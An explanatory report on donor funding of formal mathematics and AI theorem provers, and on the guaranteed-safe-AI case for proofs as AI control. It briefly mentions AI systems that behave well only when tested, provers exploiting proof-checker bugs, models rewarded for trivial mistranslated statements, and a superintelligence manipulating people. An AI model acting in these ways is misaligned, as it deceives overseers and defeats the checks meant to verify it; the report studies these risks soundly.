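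Another team is using a grant to build a link between Lean and Macaulay2, a program for algebraic computation. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that x² − y² = 0 whenever x + y = 0. Macaulay2 can find the multiplier x − y, and Lean then needs only to confirm that (x − y)(x + y) = x² − y². In harder problems, finding the multipliers may take a long computation, but checking them remains routine. As with `bv_decide`, Lean checks the evidence it receives. The link would also let Macaulay2 users generate Lean proofs, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Bridging Proof and Computation*.

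The largest project with a published budget concerns Isabelle, the older proof assistant. The University of Sheffield's *Sheffield to lead $1M project on AI-powered theorem proving* values it at about $1 million, shared among Sheffield, the University of Copenhagen and King's College London. Andrei Popescu, who leads the project, wants Isabelle to learn from earlier definitions and proofs in a highly structured form, using category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the maps between them. He considers large language models versatile but less transparent and less reliable than this approach.

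The project's research directions include program synthesis, and if the tools work, people who verify programs in Isabelle should also benefit indirectly.

### The one project on program verification

Pedro Ribeiro and Frank Soboczenski, computer scientists at the University of York, work on reactive programs. A reactive program, such as a robot's controller, keeps running and responds to events, whereas a sorting function returns an answer and stops. A reactive program's specification therefore has to cover behaviour over time, for example by requiring that a robot arm never moves while its safety gate is open.

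The standard method is to show that the program refines the specification. In the simplest version, this means that the specification allows every sequence of events the program can produce. A controller that sometimes moves the arm between "gate opens" and "gate closes" fails, and that sequence is a counterexample. Refinement orders programs from loose specifications to detailed designs. Such an order is a complete lattice if every collection of its members has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. This structure gives general laws that an engineer can use to prove a refinement without enumerating behaviours.

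A model checker enumerates a system's states, and their number soon becomes unmanageable. Ten components with ten states each have ten billion combined states. The York team plans to train a language model on a synthetic dataset of refinement claims, with proofs of the true ones and counterexamples to the false ones, and to combine the model with existing refinement checkers. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Large Language Models For Lattice-Theoretic Reasoning of Reactive Programs*, the dataset should also serve as a benchmark for other models.

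*Large Language Models for Verification of Reactive Programs* (2026), a conference abstract, says that the dataset is still being built and the evaluation is still to come, so there is no evidence yet about how well the approach works. Of the projects with a clear class, this project is the closest to verification-based safety, because it checks a system's behaviour over time against a formal rule. But the approach requires an exact mathematical description of the program. Engineers can write one for a robot's controller, but nobody has a comparable description of a large neural network's effects on the world.

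### Prizes and other donors

In 2023, before it funded projects, XTX created the $10 million AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO Prize) to encourage AI models that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Competitors for a prize must fund their own work until it is awarded, which favours groups that already have money.

Numina, a nonprofit with headquarters in France, won the first progress prize in July 2024 with a model called NuminaMath 7B. The contest scored final answers, not proofs, but Numina has since released datasets of formalized problems and two systems that write proofs in Lean, Kimina-Prover and Numina-Lean-Agent. It isn't clear how much the prize money helped with this later work. Exame's *OpenAI destina US$ 5 milhões para estudar matemática produzida por IA* (2026) notes that models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached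 the gold-medal standard in 2025.

Another prize pays directly for formalization. Justin Sun, the founder of the cryptocurrency network TRON, offers up to $1 million for each of 50 mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026 the first award went to four researchers for a Lean formalization of Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, according to the press release *Justin Sun Prize and MathDB Award First Prize for Lean Formalization* (Office of Justin Sun, 2026), which doesn't include the size of the award. MathDB, a research platform led by the Caltech mathematician Tony Yue Yu, verifies the Lean code and reviews the accompanying written explanation.

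XTX is also giving Imperial £5 million for a new centre, the Langlands Lab, to study how AI could transform mathematical research and doctoral training (Imperial College London, *£5 million grant to establish new laboratory for AI-assisted mathematics at Imperial*, 2026). This is a change from paying for AI tools to studying how mathematicians will work and train with them.

The same month, the Simons Foundation, which has supported the Lean FRO since its launch, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians navigate the rapid rise of AI in their field (Simons Foundation, 2026). Each company committed $5 million, so the foundation is presumably contributing the other $5 million. Anthropic's share includes computing and access to its Claude models, according to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026).

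The foundation will award the money, partly through an open call, for workshops, conferences and other programmes where mathematicians will assess AI-assisted results, learn the tools and agree on standards for their use. Nine days before the announcement, OpenAI had published a collection of mathematical results from one of its internal models, some with Lean formalizations. As Exame explains, the new programme supports the work of understanding a proof's strategy and why it matters, which is different from checking the proof.

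OpenAI said that its contribution should help mathematicians build on AI results "including the results we recently published", so some of its money may pay for outside experts to study OpenAI's own results. David Spergel, the foundation's president, said that the mathematical community should drive the discussion of how these tools are evaluated and used, rather than any single company or institution. Because the foundation chooses the recipients, the companies have less control over who evaluates the tools, but the researchers will still depend on the companies for models and computing.

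## Why do some safety researchers count formal mathematics as safety work?

Hardly any of the donors described so far mention AI safety. The case for counting their grants as safety spending comes from researchers who doubt that testing alone will ever justify trusting a very capable AI system, and who want proofs as well. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known version of that case. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The lead author, David Dalrymple, was then at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder.

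### What guaranteed safe AI requires

Some safety researchers object that testing can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safety measures within a day. A capable system might also notice that it is being tested and behave well only then. These researchers point to civil engineering as a better model. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures eventually brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Bridge engineers had an easier task, though, because everyone agreed on what counted as a collapse, while unsafe AI behavior is harder to define.

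The paper defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model predicts what would happen after each output, and it must cover every future effect that matters to the specification. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, those effects include what the person does next and how their body responds. The specification states which effects are acceptable and how much risk society will tolerate, which the authors would ideally leave to collective deliberation. The verifier supplies the guarantee. The strongest guarantee is a formal proof that the system meets the specification for every input. It can also be an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate as computing time grows.

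Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it were built. The three scales are separate, so level 4 on one doesn't correspond to level 4 on another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator that learned from data | Judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
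| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, with a black-box AI as interpreter | Standard tests, comparable across systems |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited, tractable properties | Randomized tests from a template |
| 4 | Models with proofs that they soundly simplify physical laws | Logic at the top, with neural networks for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
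| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, with access to the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Probabilistic method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The level 6 method, aimed first at likely failures |
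| 8 | – | – | As level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | – | – | Sound upper limit on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | – | – | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The paper calls for a verifier at level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, falls in the lower half of the paper's scale. A safety proof that Lean's kernel accepted would be at level 9. Level 10 also requires a proof that people can read, but the paper treats level 9 as enough for formal proofs, because people then need to understand only the short program that checks them.

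Even a perfect proof inherits the world model's errors. According to the paper, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification for n steps should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a proof covering 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 99.9% if the error rate is one in a million and about 37% if it is one in a thousand.

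People are the hardest thing to model. One proposal is to list a set of possible behaviours, without assigning probabilities to them, and require the guarantee to hold for every one. A proof that a self-driving car is safe would then cover both a pedestrian who waits and one who steps into the road. A wider set makes the guarantee stronger, but a car that must allow for anything a pedestrian might do may be unable to drive at all.

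How much an AI prover could contribute depends on the task. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification is that both programs do the same thing and that the new one lacks certain kinds of security hole. The world model is little more than a list of permitted inputs and some assumptions about what an attacker can do, so a better prover would remove much of the difficulty. Another example is an AI system that designs geoengineering schemes, where the world model has to describe the climate. A better prover would do little for this task until someone had a trustworthy climate model.

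### The earlier case for provable safety

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research called mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. However intelligent a system is, it can't prove a false statement or do something provably impossible.

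Tegmark and Omohundro base their design on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program arrives with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. They want to extend this to physical devices. Graphics processors would run only programs with valid proofs, and DNA synthesizers and drones wouldn't operate without proofs of safety. A terrorist group that wanted to make and spread a virus would then face a check at each of several stages.

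Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work of building a verified program into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, generating the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. People would control the specification with help from AI systems, and AI would do most of the rest. They expect the finished programs to be ordinary code, because neural networks look too messy inside to verify. A neural network would learn the task, and AI systems would convert what it had learned into that code.

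The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI". The argument for "only" starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in all models has a proof. Because a computer has finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AGI may find. This is right for a precisely described finite machine, because checking every state would itself amount to a proof. But that proof might be too long for anyone to find or store, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

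Their more practical argument, which doesn't rely on Gödel, is that an adversary can manufacture reassuring evidence, such as good test results, but not a valid proof of a false statement. This is an advantage of proofs over tests, although a proof guarantees only what its statement covers.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their approach may not be the only route to quantitative guarantees, and they want testing to continue alongside it. They also expect useful partial results even if the most ambitious version fails, such as computers proven to reject any login without the right credentials.

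### Where AI provers enter

In both papers, AI provers would make up for a shortage of expert labour. People have verified an entire operating system kernel, seL4, but Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort as "gargantuan". Larger systems would need far longer proofs, which few people could write or would want to read.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but the time needed to check a proof in Metamath, a minimalist proof assistant, grows only in proportion to its length. One Metamath checker is about 300 lines of Python. Lean's kernel is much larger but still tiny compared with an AI model. An untrusted AI system can therefore search for proofs, as the outside solver does for Lean's `bv_decide`.

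Breaking a proof into parts makes the search easier. Suppose a proof is a string of 40 symbols, each 0 or 1, so there are about 1.1 trillion candidates. If the prover can guess an intermediate result that splits the proof into two halves of 20 symbols, it has to search only about 2.1 million. Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to be good at finding such intermediate results. Large libraries help for a similar reason, because every theorem in Mathlib is an intermediate result that a prover doesn't have to find again.

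The provers would learn from mathematics. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a training loop based on earlier work by their co-author Christian Szegedy. A translation model turns the mathematical and computer science literature into formal statements, which a prover tries to prove. If the prover succeeds, and the formal statement helps prove other results in the way its prose original does, the translation counts as correct and becomes training data. The prover also learns from its own successful proofs.

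The loop needs human-checked translations and a stock of existing formal theorems to get started. Kevin Buzzard's dataset of research-level statements would help with the translations, and Mathlib already supplies many theorems. The dataset is the most direct connection between the donors' grants and the safety agenda, though its funders and the people who proposed the loop had different purposes.

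The authors also think such a prover would be fairly safe to train, because it would work only with a proof assistant and know little beyond mathematics and computer science. A commenter on *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a LessWrong post about ARIA's programme, similarly hoped that people could use limited AI tools to build safe AGI without first building a less safe AGI. This reasoning doesn't apply to general-purpose models, and companies that build those now do some of the most prominent work in Lean, including Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem.

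AI systems could also help with specifications by proposing them, criticizing them and finding cases where two candidate specifications give different answers. But a prover can't determine which specification people should want.

### The argument as a chain

Nothing in this argument depends on donors caring about safety. Grants for formal mathematics would make AI safer if all of the following held.

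| Link | What has to be true | Question that tests it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funding improves provers | The grants lead to better provers than would otherwise exist | Would the same tools exist without the philanthropic money? |
| Provers carry over to software | Skill at proving theorems transfers to proofs about programs | Can AI provers trained on mathematics verify software? |
| Provers carry over to AI systems | Proofs can cover an AI system and what it does in the world | Can proofs give guarantees about an AI system and its effects in the world? |
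| The checker holds | No false theorem gets through, even when a capable AI looks for bugs | Can a proof checker withstand an AI that exploits its bugs? |
| The specification is right | The formal statement matches what people intended | Who checks that a formal statement says what was meant? |
| Developers adopt the result | Companies use verified systems, by choice or by law | Does this funding advance safety, capability or both? |

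If each of these six links had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones above it, the whole chain would have about a one-in-four chance of holding. Some benefits need fewer links. Verified software for a power grid, for example, would be valuable even if nobody ever proved anything about a large AI model. The plan also carries a risk that the chain leaves out. If formal mathematics makes AI systems more capable, the funding could speed up the dangers that the proofs are supposed to control.

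Dalrymple and colleagues argue that cost could help persuade developers to adopt verification. Developers have to pay for thorough testing again with each new AI system, but they could reuse good specifications and verification methods. Each later system would then be cheaper to verify, and developers would be less tempted to skip safety work. This works best when new systems do the same jobs as old ones, since a new setting needs a new world model. Tegmark and Omohundro instead propose that governments require makers of powerful hardware to block programs without proofs, much as drug regulators require evidence from trials.

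Verification-based safety may be hardest to adopt for general-purpose chatbots, the products AI companies are best known for. In a comment collected in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, Dalrymple, who posts on LessWrong as davidad, accepted that very capable general-purpose chatbots would probably also need "ambitious value alignment". He hoped the economy could gain enormously from advanced AI without people having direct access to such chatbots, if they agreed on specifications and used the AI through those. Joe Collman replied that a malicious superintelligence could still manipulate people indirectly, and that he expected more from something called "guaranteed safe". Dalrymple's proposal would also require companies that sell general-purpose chatbots to change their business substantially.

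### The dispute under the AI for Math Fund's announcement

The launch of the AI for Math Fund in December 2024 led to a debate on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. Under *Announcement AI for Math Fund*, one commenter wrote that it wasn't clear anyone should want to advance AI for mathematics. A defender of the fund replied that this work was "critical for guaranteed safe AI" and for many other approaches that don't simply extend current alignment methods. The defender agreed that it carried risks, as all advances in AI capability do, but thought it better than most investments in general capabilities.

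The critics had two worries about capability. One was that better mathematical AI would help automate machine learning research and bring on an intelligence explosion sooner, a rapid cycle in which AI systems improve AI. The defender thought this plausible but considered programming ability the bigger factor, and wasn't convinced by the argument that systems based on language models might be unable to produce such an explosion. The other worry was that the fund would draw mathematically talented people into capabilities work, especially people who don't think much about the risks. The critic who raised it called guaranteed safe AI too speculative to count in the fund's favour, but also suspected that the fund might at most slightly speed up something DeepMind was likely to finish anyway.

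The defender answered the charge of speculation by saying that engineers already use closely related methods for assurance, and challenged the critics to name a less speculative plan for superintelligence. The alternatives the defender listed included stopping all AI development and trusting that AI systems could supervise each other. This is a fair challenge to anyone who favours an alternative, but it doesn't show that guaranteed safe AI will work, because every available plan could be unlikely to succeed.

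The sceptical side then said it would prefer to create safety guarantees first and add AI capabilities when they arrived. The defender replied that this was already the idea, and that creating such guarantees would itself require real advances in AI. Both have a point. People can work on specifications and world models without better provers, but they can't find out whether verification works at scale until provers can handle it. The critics' remark about DeepMind also weakens both sides, because if strong provers were coming anyway, the fund did little harm or good by hastening them.

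The fund's first grants don't fit the safety argument for formal mathematics well, since only one clearly went to program verification. A donor who accepted that argument would have had reason to put more into neglected parts of verification, such as specifications.

Others doubt that labour is the main obstacle. A commenter on a LessWrong post about *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* thought the approach probably wouldn't work "even with vast amounts of AI labor", but was still a reasonable long shot to give to AI researchers. If that is right, better provers would ease the labour shortage without making the approach workable. Doubts about whether a proof would hold in the real world are older. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher, who warned that a safety proof might become irrelevant the next time physicists revised their theories.

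Smaller projects face the same question. In Rajarshi's *There is no systematic pipeline for graduate level formal…*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a mathematician at the University of Bonn sought feedback on a project to produce formal proofs as training data for "mathematical AI safety". A commenter couldn't see from the post why more contributions to Mathlib would make AI safer, or what anyone would use a proof-writing AI for. The commenter also thought the project addressed the risks of AI systems being too stupid, when the larger danger was that they would be too clever. A full answer would have to explain each step from formal proofs to safer AI.

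### What the donors say they are buying

The people behind the AI for Math Fund describe it as a way to advance mathematics. In Renaissance Philanthropy's launch announcement, Alex Gerko spoke of giving mathematicians the tools to advance their field, and the mathematician Terence Tao, an adviser to the fund, spoke of new kinds of collaboration. Renaissance Philanthropy now describes the aim as advancing "the pace and impact of math discovery". Both sides of the LessWrong dispute could cite Tom Kalil, who hoped for verifiable code and for better reasoning by AI systems.

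Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a more surprising case. It is one of the largest philanthropic funders of AI safety research and knows the safety arguments well, but it supported Lean's parent organization as a way to speed up science. In May 2025 it recommended $1.1 million over two years for Convergent Research, the nonprofit behind the Lean focused research organization (FRO). The money came through the Abundance & Growth Fund, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants. It isn't clear how much of the money, if any, helped Lean, because the grant was for general support and Convergent Research has launched almost a dozen FROs in several sciences.

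Convergent Research's other donors include some with a declared interest in AI safety. Its *About us* page lists the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, along with the OpenAI Foundation and Harmonic, a company that builds AI for mathematics. The list doesn't show which donors funded which projects.

The Beneficial AI Foundation seems the most likely source of a safety-motivated gift to Lean, since its stated purpose is to ensure that AI doesn't cause harm. But its US tax filings show no sign of one. Grantable's *Beneficial AI Foundation* shows two grants in 2024, totaling about $360,000, and assets of $721,000. Impala, another database of US charities, lists the recipients as the University of California, Berkeley, and the Good Ventures Foundation. The gift to Convergent may have come later or by a route that these databases don't cover, and it may have had nothing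 to do with Lean. The foundation would have had to raise new money before making a gift of several million dollars.

Governments have funded this kind of work explicitly for safety. In the UK, ARIA did so under the title *Mathematics for Safe AI*, and Yoshua Bengio joined its Safeguarded AI programme as scientific director in August 2024.

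## Does formal mathematics make AI systems more capable?

Critics of the AI for Math Fund worried that better mathematical AI would speed up AI research and make AI more capable in general. A proof checker helps developers train models to do mathematics, because it can grade any number of attempts without human help. It is harder to establish how much that training improves their other abilities.

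### How a proof checker trains a model

Developers often improve a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Proofs are harder to score than numerical answers. A computer can compare a number with an answer key, but a correct proof can be worded in many ways, and an expert may need hours to read one. Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, cites the labour of reading proofs as a reason to grade them with Lean, which it uses for its own test of 68 mathematical problems.

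In training, one round with Lean as the grader works like this:

1. An autoformalizer translates a prose problem, such as "the sum of two odd numbers is even", into a Lean statement.
2. The prover writes many candidate proofs of that statement, say 100.
3. Lean checks every candidate and accepts or rejects it.
4. The training program gives each accepted proof a reward of 1 and each rejected one a reward of 0.
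5. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it becomes more likely to write proofs like the accepted ones.

Suppose a model proves a given statement in 2% of its attempts. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the model finds at least one valid proof about 87% of the time. A person who spent 20 minutes on each attempt would need more than 33 hours to check them all, but Lean can identify the valid proof with some computing time. If training then raises the success rate to 10%, the model needs only 22 attempts for a 90% chance of a proof, down from 114.

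The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but often they aren't, and repeating a bad strategy adds little to the chance of success. Meta (2026), which has used AI agents to formalize 26 textbooks, lists "frontal assault" among its agents' failures, in which an agent keeps trying the same strategy.

A harder problem is that a model learns nothing from a statement it never proves. If it succeeds once in a million tries, 100 tries have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing anything to reward. Developers therefore look for easier statements that lead up to hard ones, or split a hard proof into lemmas, which are intermediate results. Splitting shortens the search, as in Tegmark and Omohundro's example of a proof cut in half, and lets the model earn a reward during training for each lemma that Lean accepts.

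Translation errors do less damage in training than elsewhere. If the autoformalizer mistranslates a problem, the result may still be a true statement worth proving, and the kernel checks the proof just as reliably. Mistranslations do harm when the resulting statement is trivial, because the model is then rewarded without solving a real problem.

### From AlphaProof to perfect Putnam scores

OpenAI built a Lean prover in 2022, before the donors began funding this work. Its training method, "statement curriculum learning", has the model practise on statements of graded difficulty and learn from each proof it finds before moving to harder ones. The prover solved some problems from American school competitions and two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). One of its published proofs uses `norm_num`, a Mathlib tactic that does arithmetic.

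Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applied the idea on a much larger scale. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million prose problems into some 80 million Lean statements, and AlphaProof trained on them. When AlphaProof couldn't solve a problem, it generated many variants and trained on those. For a claim about all whole numbers, a variant might cover only the even ones. In 2024 it became the first AI system to reach medal standard at the IMO, with a silver.

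The Chinese company DeepSeek followed a similar path with DeepSeek-Prover. The first version, in 2024, was trained on many synthetic Lean proofs, and the second, in 2025, used reinforcement learning to break a goal into smaller ones. DeepSeek reported that the second version solved 49 of the 658 problems (about 7%) then in PutnamBench, a Lean collection of problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. By 30 September 2026, several provers had reported solving all 672 problems in an enlarged PutnamBench, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026). One of them, Logical Intelligence's Aleph, had reported this by January, according to the reference list of *h1* (2026).

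Old Putnam problems have published solutions, so memorization may account for part of these scores. The December 2025 competition was a cleaner test because its 12 problems were new. The table gives results on that competition and on the IMO, mostly from a comparison in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

| System | Developer | How it works | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
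| AlphaProof | Google DeepMind | Reinforcement learning on autoformalized problems, then on variants of the target | Silver standard, IMO 2024 |
| Aristotle | Harmonic | A proof-search model that explores a tree of possible steps, guided by prose reasoning | Gold standard, IMO 2025 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | ByteDance | A model that learns to call tools while it works | 11 of 12, Putnam 2025 |
| AxiomProver | Axiom Math | Existing general models with further reinforcement learning on Lean | 12 of 12, Putnam 2025 |
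| Numina-Lean-Agent | Numina | An open-source agent | 12 of 12, Putnam 2025 |

AxiomProver solved eight of the 12 problems within the time limit that students face, according to Latent Space's *Scaling Past Informal AI* (2026). The best student scored 110 points out of 120, and a DeepSeek model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language scored 103. Nobody knows what either would have scored with more time, so the full marks AxiomProver earned after the limit don't establish that Lean has a large lead.

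These provers have also done some research mathematics. Aristotle and AxiomProver have each formalized solutions to open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Numina's agent formalized the Brascamp–Lieb theorem with two human experts. But one of Axiom's proofs was actually a literature search result that had been misrepresented, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*. Axiom now publishes in journals, and its mathematician Ken Ono told Axios that the company pairs a human-readable proof with a Lean version.

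All five systems in the table write Lean, which donors have helped to maintain since July 2023. Donors had less to do with the training data. The AI for Math Fund announced its first grants in September 2025, so its datasets can't have contributed to AlphaProof's silver or Aristotle's gold. Numina has the closest connection to the donors, through the prize it won from XTX in 2024. The grants' main contribution to the provers so far has been a better-maintained language and checker, which matters a good deal to companies that use them constantly. *AXLE*, a paper on the Lean tools that Axiom Math built for its own provers and opened to the public, reports more than 500 million requests so far. Axiom also used the tools to train its models.

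### The giant formalizations of 2026

Autoformalization began to work in earnest in 2026, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). The most striking case is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic published a complete Lean proof that dozens of agents running its Claude model wrote over 11 days in August. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, though they occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement.

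The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together. The agents succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, who also works at Anthropic, built with colleagues at Columbia University. Their laboratory, DAPLab (2026), describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. One agent can prove a theorem by assuming three smaller ones, while other agents prove those three. The platform also keeps statements and proofs in separate files, so Lean doesn't have to recheck a long proof whenever another theorem refers to it. Before work began on a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, and they caught several false ones early.

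The finished proof has 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. The agents produced about six billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 200,000 per theorem. The result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and an independent kernel also accepted it. Comparator, Lean's tool for judging untrusted proofs, confirmed that the theorem matches Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. These checks matter because Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug outside the kernel that let the company "prove" the theorem in a few lines, with an extra axiom that Claude's proof doesn't use.

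Claude's proof builds on Mathlib, adapts 106 files from Kevin Buzzard's project at Imperial and an earlier Lean project, and follows Buzzard's blueprint for its opening steps. Most of the code is machine-written and not yet in a form that Mathlib's maintainers would accept. Buzzard examined it and thought it was robust enough for others to build on.

In November 2026 Axiom announced that its agents had formalized an even larger body of work, the Stacks Project, an open reference on algebraic geometry that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. Its roughly 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines of Lean, according to Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. The team gave the agents a loose hierarchy, within which they found their own tasks. The figures come from the company, and Mehta's article mentions no outside check, so the evidence is weaker than for Fermat.

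Sixteen million lines is about seven times the size of Mathlib, but it comes to about 2,100 lines of Lean per page of prose. Some of that code may cover background that the book takes for granted. Even so, line count is a poor measure of how much mathematics the code contains, and AI agents have little reason to write concisely unless asked.

OpenAI has used Lean differently, to check its model's new results. In August 2026 it announced ten such results, in fields from group theory to cryptography. Finding them cost about $2,000 in total, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which afterwards formalized each argument in Lean.

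OpenAI's much larger release in October was less thorough. It contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, and OpenAI withdrew three within a day because of a sign error. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others might contain faults. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who is linking a number theory database to Mathlib, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He is concerned about the results without Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

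Work on this scale no longer requires a large company. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a proof of about 2.8 million lines that cost about $25,000 in AI subscriptions and rented servers, not counting the team's time. The workflow needed more human planning than Anthropic's, with about 90 milestones that each specified the definitions and the Lean statement to prove. *Lean Pool* (2026) describes an archive of 3.2 million lines in which AI agents collect existing formalization projects, update them when Mathlib changes and shorten their code.

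Developers can also train the next provers on all this code. A 13-million-line proof on a public website contains far more worked examples than the hundreds of theorem statements that Buzzard's team is writing with its grant. The experts' statements should be better examples of how to translate research mathematics into Lean, but a shortage of Lean code is less of an obstacle than it was when donors began paying for datasets.

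### Gold medals without Lean

In December 2024 it was reasonable to think that advanced mathematics might need proof assistants. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) reported that models reasoning in ordinary language had mostly succeeded only at school mathematics, up to the level of the AIME, an American qualifying exam. The paper raised the question of how far developers could get by simply scaling up that approach.

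At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think and an OpenAI model both reached gold-medal standard with proofs written in ordinary language and graded by people. Harmonic's Aristotle reached the same standard with formal proofs in Lean, so neither approach had an obvious advantage.

Later research results support the same conclusion. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had solved the planar unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. It concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion. The model took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 hours to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving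 problems that stumped researchers*, so the use of Lean came after the mathematical idea.

Lean may still have contributed to these models. Formal proofs may have been part of their training, which the companies haven't fully described. But this evidence undercuts the strongest version of the capability worry, that AI systems could reach this level only with tools the donors support.

Lean remains useful for checking which of a model's proofs are correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) covers its model's attempts to solve ten research-level problems in ordinary language, and OpenAI acknowledged that the correctness of these attempts was hard to establish without expert review. Better autoformalization may remove that bottleneck. A model could write a proof in English, an autoformalizer could translate it into Lean, and the result of Lean's check could serve as the reward for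 the English proof. This would train the model's ordinary-language reasoning, but a mistranslated statement would be more serious than in Lean-only training, because the model could be rewarded for an argument that proves something else.

### Does skill in Lean carry over to other reasoning?

A good experiment would train two copies of the same model with the same amount of computing, one on Lean proofs and the other on ordinary mathematics and code. It would then test both on tasks that don't involve Lean, such as answering questions in biology or law, or diagnosing a fault in a large program. The second copy is essential because almost any extra training might help, and the question is whether Lean helps more than the alternatives.

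The developers' claims about transfer don't rest on a comparison like this. Ashvin Swaminathan, a member of Axiom's technical staff, called mathematics "a transferable skill" when the company announced its Stacks formalization. According to Madrona's *AGI Needs Formal Reasoning. Carina Hong is Building it at Axiom*, Axiom's founder, Carina Hong, argues that AI will reach general intelligence through mathematics. Madrona is an investment firm, and Axiom sells the approach. The evidence on its page is AxiomProver's high score on a software verification benchmark, but that benchmark also uses Lean. The score may show that skill carries over from theorems to programs, but that is a smaller step than from Lean to general reasoning.

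Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine that companies are interested in formal mathematics because they think the key to general intelligence is combining machine learning's insights with the precision of mathematics. That explains why they invest in it, but it doesn't show how much the work improves their AI systems.

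There is better evidence for transfer in the other direction, from general ability to skill in formal mathematics. Galois, a formal verification company, found in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was surprisingly good at interactive theorem proving, though it still needed a person as project manager. The Fermat proof came from a general-purpose research model, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention any special training in Lean. In September 2026, a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity compared writing Lean to writing Python, as something people now leave to AI. None of this shows that training in Lean improves general ability.

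Anthropic does report that writing Lean seems to help Claude prove new results, because Claude can use partial proofs to check its hypotheses, much as it uses numerical simulations. This benefit comes from having Lean available during the work. It may not make Claude better at mathematics without Lean, just as a calculator helps a student get more sums right without improving their mental arithmetic.

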